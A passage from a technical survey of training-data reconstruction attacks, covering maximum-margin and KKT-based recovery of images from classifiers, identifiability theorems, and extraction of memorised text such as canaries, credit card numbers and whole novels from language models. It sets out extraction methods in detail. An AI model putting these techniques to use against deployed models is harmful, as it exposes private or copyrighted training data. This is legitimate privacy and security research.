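where ℓ_i is the loss on example i. Once again the weights are a sum of gradients at the training examples. Examples with high losses tend to have larger coefficients, and Buzaglo and colleagues found that these were easier to reconstruct.

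This equation holds approximately whenever training reaches a small enough gradient, whereas the maximum-margin equation may hold only after an extremely long training run. That probably explains why weight decay made the attack work on networks with ordinary initial weights. Weight decay also made the attack work on a small convolutional network, whose first-layer filters were only three pixels wide and so could not contain a whole picture. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, weight decay had prevented Alexnet from fitting random labels, but here it made many training images easier to recover, so a technique that limits memorisation of labels may still expose the inputs.

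Recovery became harder as training sets grew. Buzaglo and colleagues could reconstruct all of the training data from some networks trained on ten images, but at most 8% from the two-class networks trained on 500. Their largest test used 5,000 images and a network with two hidden layers of 10,000 neurons each, with about 130 million weights in total. It produced only a few dozen good reconstructions, even though most of the training images were on or close to the margin.

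### Larger images through transfer learning

All of these images were at most 32 pixels wide. Oz, Yehudai and colleagues recovered larger ones in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) by attacking a common kind of classifier. Developers with little data often pass each image through a large public model, which turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding. They then train a small network to classify the embeddings.

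Oz and colleagues trained such networks on 100 images of food or of plants and animals, each resized to 224 by 224 pixels. Each embedding had 768 numbers. Nearly all of the two-class networks classified more than 95% of new images correctly, so this is a more realistic test than the earlier ones.

The attack first solves the stationarity equation for the embeddings, which is easier than solving it for pixels because a 224-by-224 colour image contains about 150,000 values. It then looks for an image whose embedding points in nearly the same direction as the recovered one. This second step takes about half an hour of computing per image, so Oz and colleagues could not convert all of their 25,000 to 50,000 candidate embeddings. At first they used the true embeddings to choose the best 40. They then developed a way to choose without the training data, by grouping similar candidates and converting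 one representative of each group.

Many of the resulting pictures clearly resembled training images, but the second stage makes their quality hard to interpret. For one public model, CLIP, Oz and colleagues used an image generator that produces natural-looking pictures from embeddings. Even from a less accurate embedding, the generator could produce a good picture of the right kind of object, so a convincing picture of a pizza does not show that the classifier's weights contained that particular image. The similarity between the recovered and true embeddings is better evidence because it does not depend on the generator.

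### An attacker who knows every example but one

In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) study an "informed adversary" who knows the weights, the training procedure and every training example except one, and has to reconstruct the missing example. They acknowledge that such an attacker is unrealistic, but they study it because a defence that works against this attacker should also work against weaker ones.

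For simple models such as logistic regression, which applies the probability formula for logits to a single weighted sum of the inputs, the attacker can calculate the missing example exactly. Let r_i be the predicted probability for example i minus its true label, which is now 0 or 1. If the model has an added constant and training has reached the minimum of the loss, then

$$\sum_i r_i=0,\qquad \sum_i r_i x_i=0$$

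The attacker can calculate every term except those for the missing example. Suppose the known values of r_i add up to 0.2, and the known values of r_i x_i add up to (0.6, 0.1). The missing example must have r = −0.2 and rx = (−0.6, −0.1), so x = (3, 0.5).

Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues trained a second network, the "reconstructor", to take a classifier's weights and output the missing image. The attacker can produce training data for the reconstructor by adding a different image to the known examples each time and training a new classifier. This method recovered recognisable images from classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including a convolutional network with 55,000 parameters.

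The reconstructor works on the same principle as the weight-reader in the secret-string experiment, but its task is much easier. It is trained on classifiers that differ from the target by a single training example, whereas the weight-reader was trained on classifiers that shared no secrets with its targets. The reconstructor's success shows that one image can affect the weights enough to be reconstructed from them, but not that an attacker could do this without knowing the rest of the training data.

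Balle and colleagues also tested differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single example. Noise too weak to protect against membership inference by an informed adversary still prevented accurate reconstruction.

### Recovering the whole training set

The maximum-margin method can recover only examples on the margin. Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2026) avoided this limit in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* by starting from a simpler model trained with squared error. In their random features model, the first layer has fixed random weights and only the last layer learns. If φ(x) is the list of first-layer outputs for input x, and the last layer's weights start at zero, gradient descent ends with

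$$\theta=\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,\varphi(x_i)$$

In general, every example contributes, because the coefficients a_i are not restricted to examples on a margin. To attack the model, Iurada and colleagues choose n candidate inputs and calculate φ for each. They then find the linear combination of the results that is closest to θ, and use its squared distance from θ as the loss. This method, called subspace projection, removes the coefficients from the search, because linear algebra gives the best ones for any set of candidates.

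One reconstruction method was tested on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs and trucks. When the classifier had about three million trained weights, ten for every pixel value in the training set, the method recovered all 100 images, and a person could hardly tell them from the originals. In some runs, ReLU caused a few images to come out as negatives. The method also recovered 20 images of 64 by 64 pixels.

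For networks in which every layer learns, Iurada and colleagues applied the same test to the change in the last layer's weights during training. They recovered 100 images in ten classes from a network with one hidden layer. Its last layer had about 1.2 million weights, so the hidden layer had about 123,000 neurons, far more than usual for so little data. They also recovered images from residual networks, a common design for image recognition, but those experiments used only ten training images.

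Two other papers from 2026 try to make such searches more reliable. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, address the problem that gradient descent can stall before the candidates reach the true images. Their method, sample splitting, waits until progress slows and then looks for a candidate x whose loss curves downwards in some direction v. It replaces this candidate with two:

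$$x^{+}=x+\eta v,\qquad x^{-}=x-\eta v$$

where η is a small distance and each new candidate gets half of the original multiplier. If η were zero, the loss would not change. Because of the downward curve, moving the two candidates apart lowers it and lets the search continue.

Shen and colleagues added splitting to three earlier methods. On 100 MNIST digits, most reconstructions improved. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, reconstructions that were already fairly good improved, while poor ones changed little. In another test, with 500 training images, the loss of Haim and colleagues' unmodified method kept falling while its reconstructions became less accurate, so an attacker could not have detected the decline from the loss alone.

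*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, May 2026) proves that, for the random features model, minimising this kind of loss approximately recovers every training example with high probability if the network is wide enough. Earlier guarantees of this kind applied only to infinitely wide networks. The proof assumes that the search finds the exact minimum, which gradient descent may not do, and that the activation function is bounded, which excludes ReLU.

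An attacker can also make the search smaller. Under ordinary gradient descent, every change to a first-layer neuron's weights is a weighted sum of training inputs, so the total change shows which combinations of pixels those inputs can contain. If there are 100 training images with 3,072 pixel values each, all of them can be written as combinations of at most 100 patterns, and the attacker can search for about 100 numbers per image instead of 3,072. In experiments on artificial data and CIFAR-10, this gave better reconstructions than searching over all the pixels.

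### What does the attacker need to know?

All of these attacks require the trained weights and the network's design. The table compares what else they need.

| Method | Other knowledge required | Unknown examples in the main image tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haim and colleagues | Pixel range; upper limit on the number of examples | 500 | Dozens recovered |
| Buzaglo and colleagues | The same | 500; 5,000 | 101 recovered; a few dozen recovered |
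| Oz and colleagues | The public model that produced the embeddings | 100 | Many recognisable images among the best 40 candidates |
| Balle and colleagues | All other examples; training procedure; similar data | 1 | Recognisable copy of the missing image |
| Iurada and colleagues | Initial weights of the last layer; length of each input vector | 100 | All recovered |

Sample splitting has the same requirements as the method it improves. The smaller search by Tansley and colleagues requires the initial weights of the first layer as well as the last.

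The pixel range is easy to know, but it matters because *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proved that without any prior, the wrong images can satisfy the equation equally well. Knowing the length of the input vectors is also a mild assumption if the developer rescales all inputs to a standard length. The method of Iurada and colleagues does not need the exact number of examples either. With too many candidates, it recovered the whole training set plus some duplicates, though too few candidates produced overlapping images.

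Initial weights are harder to get because developers rarely publish random starting weights. Balle and colleagues point out that an attacker would have the initial weights if the developer had started from a public model. This may not help with the newest methods, because developers who adapt a public model often add a new last layer with random weights.

### The scale reached so far

These attacks have recovered between one and about a hundred examples from a network, and most of the images were small. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), attacks based on the KKT conditions are limited to training sets of a few thousand examples, mostly with MLPs, which fits the 5,000-image test by Buzaglo and colleagues. The 2026 methods improved the quality and completeness of the reconstructions more than the scale. Iurada and colleagues recovered sets of up to 100 images, and Shen and colleagues worked with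 up to 500. *ImpMIA* uses the KKT conditions for membership inference, checking which images in a given pool best account for the weights, so it doesn't need to construct any images.

The secret-string experimenters did not try any of these methods, and their 64-bit networks would be hard to attack with them. Many of the near-misses among their millions of training strings could be on the margin. If the attacker treated each bit as an unknown number, as these methods treat pixels, the 41,088 weights would give enough equations to solve for only about 630 strings and their multipliers. Knowing that every bit has one of two values would help, but no experiment has measured how much.

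## When do the weights single out the true training data?

The reconstruction attacks on image classifiers search for images that satisfy an equation linking the weights to the training data. If images other than the training images satisfy the equation equally well, an attack may solve it exactly and still recover the wrong images. Training data is identifiable when only one training set is consistent with the observed weights.

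Some models can never meet this condition. In *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models*, Wynne (2025) gives the example of a straight line fitted to two points. The points (0, 0) and (1, 1) give the line y = x, but so do (1, 1) and (2, 2), so nobody can tell from the line which pair produced it. Wynne points out that researchers usually blame a failed reconstruction on the attack, when the cause may be the model itself.

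### Counting equations and unknowns

Suppose a network has p trained parameters and n training inputs of d numbers each. Fitting the labels means satisfying n conditions by adjusting p parameters, so p usually has to be at least n. An attacker who knows the parameters has p equations for the dn unknown numbers in the training inputs, so p usually has to be at least dn to determine them.

For n = 100 CIFAR-10 images with d = 3,072 values each, a model needs about n = 100 parameters to fit the labels and about dn = 307,200 for its weights to determine the images. Iurada and colleagues checked both thresholds by varying the number of parameters, p, in a random features model trained on photographs of frogs and trucks. The training error fell to zero once p passed n, but the reconstruction error dropped only when p was of the order of dn. The error curves hardly differed between four random starts.

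The maximum-margin attacks have slightly more unknowns, because each candidate image also has a multiplier. Shen and colleagues count k(d + 1) unknowns for k candidates and note that recovery is impossible in general with fewer equations. Having more equations doesn't guarantee success. The network that Haim and colleagues attacked had 4.1 million parameters, against about 3.1 million unknowns for 1,000 candidates. The largest network that Buzaglo and colleagues attacked had several times as many weights as unknowns. Both attacks still recovered only dozens of images.

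Counting also assumes that the equations are independent. *Training Data Reconstruction* (Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where they are not. Suppose an attacker looks for images at which the gradient of the training loss is zero. By the chain rule, every parameter's gradient has the slope of the loss with respect to the network's output as a factor. That slope is almost zero for any image the network labels correctly with very high confidence. The attacker can therefore satisfy every equation at once by finding one such image and repeating it n times. The maximum-margin equation avoids this problem because its gradients have to add up to the weights instead of to zero.

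### A theorem for random features

Iurada and colleagues also proved a theorem about the dn threshold. As before, φ(x) is the list of first-layer outputs, or features, for an input x. Suppose an attacker has n candidate inputs whose features can be combined to give the features of every training input. If p is much larger than dn, then with very high probability every candidate x̂ is close to some training input x_i:

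$$\lVert \hat{x}-x_i\rVert_2=o(\sqrt{d})$$

All the inputs have length √d, so this means that the error becomes negligible compared with the inputs themselves as d grows.

The proof first shows that the candidates' features and the training inputs' features have exactly the same set of combinations. Each candidate must therefore satisfy

$$\varphi(\hat{x})=\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,\varphi(x_i)$$

for some coefficients a_i. After removing the linear part of the features, Iurada and colleagues show that this is possible only if x̂ points in nearly the same direction as one of the training inputs. They have to exclude every other direction in d dimensions at the same time, and that step requires p to be much larger than dn.

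The theorem assumes that the training inputs are independent draws from a distribution without heavy tails, and that n grows no faster than d. It also requires the nonlinear part of the activation function to have both even and odd components, because with an odd function such as tanh, the features of −x are the features of x with the signs reversed, so the attacker can't tell an image from its negative.

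ReLU fails this requirement because it equals t/2 + |t|/2, and the nonlinear part, |t|/2, is the same for t and −t. The test on frogs and trucks used ReLU and still worked, apart from the occasional negatives. The restriction is probably stricter than necessary, but the theorem does not cover this test.

A bigger gap between the theorem and the attack is that the theorem assumes the attacker knows every combination of the training inputs' features, whereas the trained weights are only one. The theorem also allows several candidates to be close to the same training input, which Iurada and colleagues ruled out only for n = 2. For an attacker who has just the weights, only the counting argument and the experiments support the dn threshold.

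Tansley and colleagues prove a guarantee that starts from the weights alone, but it requires a far wider network. The required width grows in proportion to d and to the fourth power of a ratio, which is the total size of the true and recovered coefficients divided by the size of the smallest true one. This ratio is at least n, so the width grows at least as fast as dn⁴. For 100 images, dn⁴ is a million times dn, before counting constants. The bound gives a sufficient width, so much narrower networks may also reveal their data.

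### How the activation function matters

Wynne makes the general point that an attacker can recover only those features of the data that the model uses. Shen and colleagues worked this out for networks with one hidden layer that satisfy the maximum-margin equation. Their neurons raise a weighted sum to a fixed power. With power 1, the network is linear, and its weights depend on the training inputs only through the sum

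$$\sum_i \lambda_i y_i x_i$$

where λ_i is the multiplier and y_i the label. With power 2, they depend only on the second-moment matrix, which contains the corresponding sums of products of two coordinates. With power 3, they depend on sums of products of three coordinates.

The table shows the difference for three possible pairs of inputs, with every multiplier and label equal to 1.

| Pair of inputs | Sum of the inputs | Second-moment matrix | Sum of x₁²x₂ |
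|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1, 0 / 0, 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) and (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1, 1 / 1, 1 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.2, 1.4) | 1, 0 / 0, 1 | 0.672 |

A linear network can't distinguish the first pair from the second, even if the attacker knows that every coordinate is 0 or 1. A quadratic network can, but it can't distinguish the first pair from the third. Knowing the inputs' lengths doesn't help, because all four inputs in those two pairs have length 1. The cubic sums differ for all three pairs.

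Shen and colleagues proved that, for powers of 3 or more, the weights almost always determine every training input on the margin under two conditions. The training inputs must have length 1 and be linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. The neurons' weights must also be varied enough to determine a general polynomial in d variables.

With cubic neurons, the second condition requires a network to have at least d(d + 1)/2 neurons, which is 2,080 for 64-bit inputs and 4.7 million for CIFAR-10 images. The CIFAR-10 network would have about 14.5 billion weights, although Shen and colleagues describe the networks that meet this condition as moderately wide.

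The condition can hold only if exactly d inputs lie on the margin, which is 3,072 images for CIFAR-10. Each neuron's incoming weights are a combination of the margin inputs, so they can be varied enough only if those inputs span all d dimensions. Since the inputs are also independent, there cannot be more than d of them. A network trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images therefore cannot satisfy the condition, however wide it is.

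### Splitting and merging training examples

Refael and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about ReLU networks: without a prior, the maximum-margin equation can have infinitely many false solutions.

This happens, for example, in a very small network with two ReLU neurons and no biases, trained on the inputs (1, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 0) with label −1. The first neuron has incoming weights (1, 0) and outgoing weight 1. The second has incoming weights (−1, 0) and outgoing weight −1. The network therefore outputs the first coordinate of its input, x₁. Both training inputs are on the margin, and the stationarity equation holds with both multipliers equal to 1.

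Now replace (1, 0) with two inputs, (1, 3) and (1, −3), each with label +1 and multiplier ½. Only the first neuron responds to them, and the equation for its incoming weights still holds:

$$\tfrac12(1,3)+\tfrac12(1,-3)=(1,0)$$

The equation for its outgoing weight holds too, because the neuron outputs 1 for both new inputs and ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. Both inputs are also on the margin. The 3 could have been any other number, so an attacker who knows all six weights exactly still can't tell which inputs the network was trained on.

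Refael and colleagues' split lemma is the general version. It replaces an input x with two inputs on opposite sides of it:

$$z_1=x+\alpha\nu,\qquad z_2=x-\beta\nu$$

Here ν is a direction and α and β are positive distances. If the original multiplier was λ, the new ones are λβ/(α + β) and λα/(α + β), so the nearer input gets the larger share. The split works in any direction as long as both new inputs activate the same neurons as x and the network classifies them the same way. The merge lemma does the reverse, replacing two inputs that have the same label and activate the same neurons with their weighted average. With photographs, the result would blend two training images.

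Some of these false inputs are not on the margin. For example, splitting (1, 0) into (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 0) also preserves the sums, but the network's outputs for them are 0.5 and 1.5. An attacker could reject such a split by checking the margin. The loss used by Haim and colleagues does not include this check, and the check would not rule out (1, 3) and (1, −3).

The main theorem extends this example to any network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons that has reached a KKT point. If the training inputs don't span the input space, for any chosen distance there is a false training set whose members all lie on the margin and farther than that distance from every true input. Each neuron's incoming weights are a combination of training inputs, so moving an input at right angles to all the training inputs doesn't change any neuron's response.

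Any set of 500 images with 3,072 values each leaves thousands of directions that the data doesn't span, and adding neurons doesn't remove them. A network can therefore have far more than dn parameters and still be consistent with infinitely many training sets. If the data spans the whole space but varies little in some direction, the size of the possible splits is limited, and this limit increases as the variation shrinks.

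Refael and colleagues extended the analysis to networks that only approximately satisfy the equation. The closer a network gets to satisfying it, the farther the false inputs can be from the true ones. They conclude that thorough training makes these attacks less reliable, but a search won't necessarily find the more distant false solutions instead of the true images.

To test what searches find, they trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on 500 random points on a sphere in 784 dimensions. They ran the attack repeatedly, starting the candidates on spheres of different sizes. The final losses were all between 330 and 332, but the best reconstructions were farther from the training points when the starting sphere was the wrong size. The loss therefore could not be used to identify the most accurate run. Since it never reached zero, these runs are not examples of the exact false solutions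 in the theorem.

In another test, they attacked networks equivalent to ones trained on CIFAR-10 images with a constant added to every pixel value. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions looked like averages of several images and vaguely resembled a few of them. With a shift of 5, the attack failed completely. Refael and colleagues suggest that developers could use a secret shift as a defence, but they acknowledge that an attacker might work out the shift from the network.

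### Why do the theorems disagree?

The theorems apply to different networks and to attackers with different knowledge.

| Work | Trained layers | Length of inputs | Activation function | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iurada and colleagues | Last only | Known | Smooth, with even and odd nonlinear parts | Candidates that match all the features are close to true inputs |
| Tansley and colleagues | Last only | Known | Bounded, not a polynomial | Weights determine all inputs approximately if the network is wide enough |
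| Shen and colleagues | Both | Known | Power of 3 or more | Weights determine the margin inputs if the neurons are varied enough |
| Refael and colleagues | Both | Unknown | ReLU | Infinitely many false training sets if the inputs don't span the space |

An attacker who knows the length of the training inputs can reject many false ones. In the small example, (1, 3) has length √10, so an attacker who knew that every training input had length 1 would reject it. No point on a sphere lies on a straight line between two others, so a known length rules out any split or merge on its own. But merging two inputs that activate the same neurons, then splitting the result in another direction, can produce two false inputs of the right length.

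Whether the first layer was trained also matters. In a random features model, the first-layer weights point in random directions, so moving an input in any direction changes its features. A first layer at a KKT point responds only to directions found in the training data. This helps explain why two results differ on data confined to a few dimensions. In Refael and colleagues' theorem, such data makes false solutions more extreme, while Tansley and colleagues prove that it reduces the network width needed for recovery. Tansley and colleagues consider only candidates within those few dimensions, which excludes splits at right angles to the data.

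The activation function explains less of the disagreement. A split at right angles to the training data doesn't change the input to any neuron, so it would work just as well with cubic neurons if the attacker didn't know the inputs' length. ReLU also allows splits in other directions, but only up to the distance at which some neuron switches on or off, which is usually short in a wide network.

Haim and colleagues recovered true images although they knew only the range of the pixel values. That range limits how an image can be split. A black pixel can't get darker, so it has to stay black in both halves of a split. Most of each MNIST digit is black, so few of its pixels can change. Grey pixels can still become lighter in one half and darker in the other, however, so the range doesn't guarantee a unique solution.

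Starting the search close to zero probably helps as well. Gradient descent moves the candidates mostly within the span of the first-layer weights, which at a KKT point lies within the span of the training images. Candidates that start close to zero should therefore stay close to the span of the training images, while those that start far away can keep components unrelated to the data.

### Convincing images that were never in the training set

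Runkel and colleagues directly tested how much the starting point matters. Their method trains a new network on the candidate images, compares its weights with those of the original network, and adjusts the images to bring the two sets of weights closer. They applied it to an affine CIFAR-10 classifier, which adds up weighted pixel values and a constant, and to a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer of 6,144 neurons. The last two columns show the average squared distance between the new weights and the original ones.

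| Starting images | Final images | Distance, affine | Distance, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Noise | 0.0011 | 0.00006 |
| True training images | Training images or close copies | 0.0014 | 0.0017 |
| Other CIFAR-10 images | Much the same as at the start | 0.0030 | 0.0064 |

Noise fit the weights slightly better than the true images did, so an attacker can't identify the training data by choosing the candidates that fit best. This is unsurprising for the affine classifier, which has 3,073 parameters, only one more than the number of values in a single image, but the other network has almost 19 million.

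Runkel and colleagues then changed the starting images in Buzaglo and colleagues' attack. When they started from CIFAR-10 photographs that were not in the training set, the attack mostly returned those photographs, although it recovered one true training image. When they started from random noise at the original, carefully tuned scale, it produced both true and false images. They displayed five that looked about equally realistic. Four were among the ten reconstructions closest to real training images, while the fifth ranked 51st and clearly didn't match its nearest training image.

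They argue that this uncertainty preserves some privacy, since an attacker without the training set can't be sure which images are real. This protection is weak. An attacker learns nothing by starting from a photograph and getting it back, but one who starts from noise and gets a close copy of a training photograph has obtained private information, even if some of the other results are false. The attacker might also identify true images in other ways, such as recognising a person or using membership inference.

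### Counting for the secret-string networks

A similar count for the 64-bit secret-string networks is a rough heuristic, not a finding of the experiment. In *Naturally learned behaviors in deep MLPs resist detection*, each network trained on about 20 million strings, or 1.3 billion bits. Its 41,088 weights contain only about 1.3 million bits, even at 32 bits each, so they can't determine the whole training set, but an attacker who wants the secrets doesn't need most of it.

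Suppose the maximum-margin equation held, and the examples on the margin were the 16 secrets and every string one bit away from a secret. Each secret has 64 such neighbours, so 1,040 strings would be on the margin. Treating every bit and multiplier as a separate unknown gives 67,600 unknowns for 41,088 equations.

But the secrets determine all their neighbours, so the only unknowns would be the secrets' 1,024 bits and the 1,040 multipliers, with about 20 equations for each unknown. Random strings on the margin would lower that ratio, because the secrets don't determine them. Each would add 65 unknowns, so about 600 of them would use up the spare equations.

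False solutions made by splitting are less of a concern here than with photographs. Every bit of a secret is at one end of its range, like a black pixel, so no secret lies between two other permitted inputs.

The count relies on the stationarity equation, which these networks don't satisfy, partly because RMSNorm cancels any overall change in the scale of its input. Halving all the weights and added constants in the first hidden layer therefore leaves the output practically unchanged. Because the maximum-margin problem favours smaller weights, shrinking that layer towards zero would keep improving the solution without ever reaching a best one, so the stationarity equation can't hold for the layer.

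The experimenters also trained the networks with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the usual size of that weight's gradients. The total change in the weights is then no longer a plain sum of gradients, so the change in a neuron's incoming weights need not be a combination of training strings. The maximum-margin theorem describes training that continues indefinitely in tiny steps, but these networks trained for a fixed number of steps. Their random starting weights may still make up part of the final ones, and an attacker who doesn't know the starting weights has another 41,088 unknowns.

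The exhaustive checks on shorter strings are better evidence that the secrets are identifiable, because they don't depend on any assumption about training. An attacker could solve an equation like the maximum-margin one instead of searching through strings, but the existing theorems don't provide such an equation for networks trained in this way.

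## What memorised text has been extracted from language models?

Researchers have recovered credit card numbers, news articles and nearly complete novels from language models, far more than they have recovered from classifiers. The main reason is that the two kinds of model produce different output. A language model takes some text and gives a probability to every possible next token. To generate text, it picks a token, adds it to the end and repeats.

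If a language model has memorised a nine-digit number, an attacker may be able to recover it one digit at a time by comparing ten probabilities at each position, or 90 in all. A classifier that accepts only that number gives one output for each complete guess. Unless its logit rises as guesses get closer, the attacker can't tell when the first digit is right and may have to try up to a billion numbers.

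Prompting a language model with the words that preceded a memorised passage in the training data also tends to make it reproduce the passage. A secret string has no surrounding text, so an attacker has no similar prompt to start from.

### Planted secrets

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, measured memorisation by adding random secrets, called canaries, to the training data. One canary was the phrase "The random number is" followed by nine random digits. They added it to a 5-megabyte collection of financial news and trained a small language model, with about 600,000 parameters, to predict the text one character at a time.

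They then calculated how likely the model found each of the billion numbers that could have filled the blank, and ranked them. A canary's exposure is

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2|R|-\log_2(\text{rank})$$

where R is the set of possible secrets. With a billion candidates, log₂|R| is about 29.9. A canary that ranks first therefore has an exposure of 29.9, one that ranks 1,000th has 19.9, and one halfway down the list has 1. The planted number ranked first.

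Most of the next most likely numbers were close variants of the canary. The second most likely had one wrong digit and about a fifteenth of the canary's probability. This resembles the gradual rise in score that makes some classifiers easy to search, where closer guesses score higher. Nobody had trained this model to reject near-misses.

A canary can rank first even if the model would not write it when prompted. Here the canary began with 2, but the most likely first digit was 0, so an attacker who always took the most likely digit would have got the first one wrong. Carlini and colleagues instead used a shortest-path search, which keeps a list of candidate numbers and repeatedly extends the most likely one by each possible digit. The search can stop when the most likely candidate is a complete number, because adding digits to the others can only lower their probability. It needed about 100,000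 queries instead of a billion.

Across many models, this search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. (Estimates can exceed 29.9 because they extrapolate from a sample of candidates.) Researchers still use exposure. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) plants codes in the data for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and measures recovery separately from exposure, because a top-ranked code may not appear in the output.

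Carlini and colleagues also looked for real secrets in models they trained on the emails of individual employees at Enron, an energy company whose emails became public during an investigation. They recovered three of the ten credit card and social security numbers they tested.

Overfitting did not explain the memorisation. In one test, exposure peaked when the model performed best on new text, and neither weight decay nor dropout prevented extraction. Differential privacy prevented it even with too little noise to give a meaningful theoretical guarantee, cutting the estimated exposure from 31 to about 3 or less.

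### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In 2021, Carlini and other researchers attacked OpenAI's language model GPT-2 without planting anything in its training data. They prompted it with text from the internet, according to *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026). They recovered hundreds of verbatim training sequences, some rare and sensitive, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Follow-up work in 2022 found that extraction succeeds more often with larger models, longer prompts, and passages that occur many times in the training data.

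The standard test for such comparisons takes 100 tokens of training text and gives the model the first 50, called the prefix. The model continues the text by always choosing the most likely next token, a method called greedy decoding. The passage counts as extracted if the model's next 50 tokens exactly match the rest of the passage, called the suffix. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) ran this test with 10,000 Enron emails on three models from the Pythia family, which differ mainly in size. The success rate was 0.76% for the model with 1 billion parameters, 1.3% for the one with 2.8 billion and 3.07% for the one with 12 billion.

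The test works poorly on chatbots, because companies train them to answer users instead of continuing a text. But in 2023, Nasr and other researchers got ChatGPT to output training data. OpenAI had not disclosed that data, so the researchers counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched a large collection of text the company had probably used. The longest was slightly over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

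### The chance of success in n attempts

Greedy decoding gives one fixed answer for each prompt, but most people use language models with some randomness, and they can try again. Hayes and colleagues therefore calculated the probability that a model produces the exact suffix in one attempt. For a passage z with a prefix of a tokens and a suffix of k tokens, it is the product

$$p_z=\prod_{t=a+1}^{a+k}\Pr(z_t\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})$$

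One run of the model on the full passage supplies every factor, so the researchers don't have to generate thousands of samples. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p_z)^n$$

and the number of attempts needed for a chance of at least p is

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

For one passage in the 12-billion-parameter model, p_z was 16.2%, so an attacker would need about six attempts on average to extract it, or 17 for a 95% chance. The greedy test missed this passage. The model ranked the correct token first for 36 tokens but second for the next one, and from there the greedy text diverged from the passage.

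With enough attempts, the extraction rate for the Enron emails rose from 1.3% to 9.04% in the 2.8-billion-parameter model and from 3.07% to 16.07% in the largest one. The rate can't reach 100%, because the sampling rule considers only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so it can never produce many of the passages.

The greedy test can overstate the risk from someone who makes only a few attempts. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the share of passages with an even chance of extraction matched the greedy rate only after more than 17 attempts. The choice of test can also change which model has the higher extraction rate. A Pythia model had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo, a model of similar size trained on the same collection, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of attempts.

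Hayes and colleagues checked that their successes were not luck by running the same calculation on 10,000 emails the model had not trained on. Of these, 0.3% had at least a 90% chance of being generated in 500,000 attempts, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. The comparison is loose because the unseen emails came from a dataset for testing spam filters and may have been less predictable than business correspondence.

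### Whole books from open-weight models

Averages over many passages can hide large differences between works. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* reports tests of 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The tests used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated p_z at every position. They counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%.

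By this standard, only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, but it had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. The table gives the percentage of each book's text that lies in a suffix with at least the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of his books.

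| Model | Book | p_z ≥ 1% | p_z ≥ 10% | p_z ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89 | 75.44 | 43.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48 | 15.00 | 4.40 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

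A model with about 70 billion parameters has more than enough capacity to memorise a novel. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 250 billion bits, while *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, or 2.2 million bits uncompressed.

The most memorised books were often popular ones, whose text also appears in many other places online. But models of similar size differed greatly on the same book, so popularity isn't the whole explanation. About 49% of *The Alchemist* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, against 4% to 6% from comparable models by DeepSeek and Alibaba. Neither company has said whether it trained on Books3, so the training data may account for some of the gap.

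The sliding-window test requires a copy of the book, since the prompts supply the text before each suffix. To see whether the model could reproduce the book without those prompts, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter*. They used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once. After the opening, the model worked only from its own earlier output, except for the chapter headings, which the researchers inserted. It produced an almost exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The opening words and headings make up very little of the book, so the rest of the text must have come from the weights. This was an extreme case, and most of the other books they tested were much harder to extract.

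Longer prefixes also extracted more text. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from the same model with 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. To check whether a good model could work out what comes next from 800 tokens without having memorised the text, the researchers tested books published after the model's training ended. In one of these, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no suffix had a probability above roughly one in 10 quadrillion, however long the prefix.

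### Books from commercial chatbots

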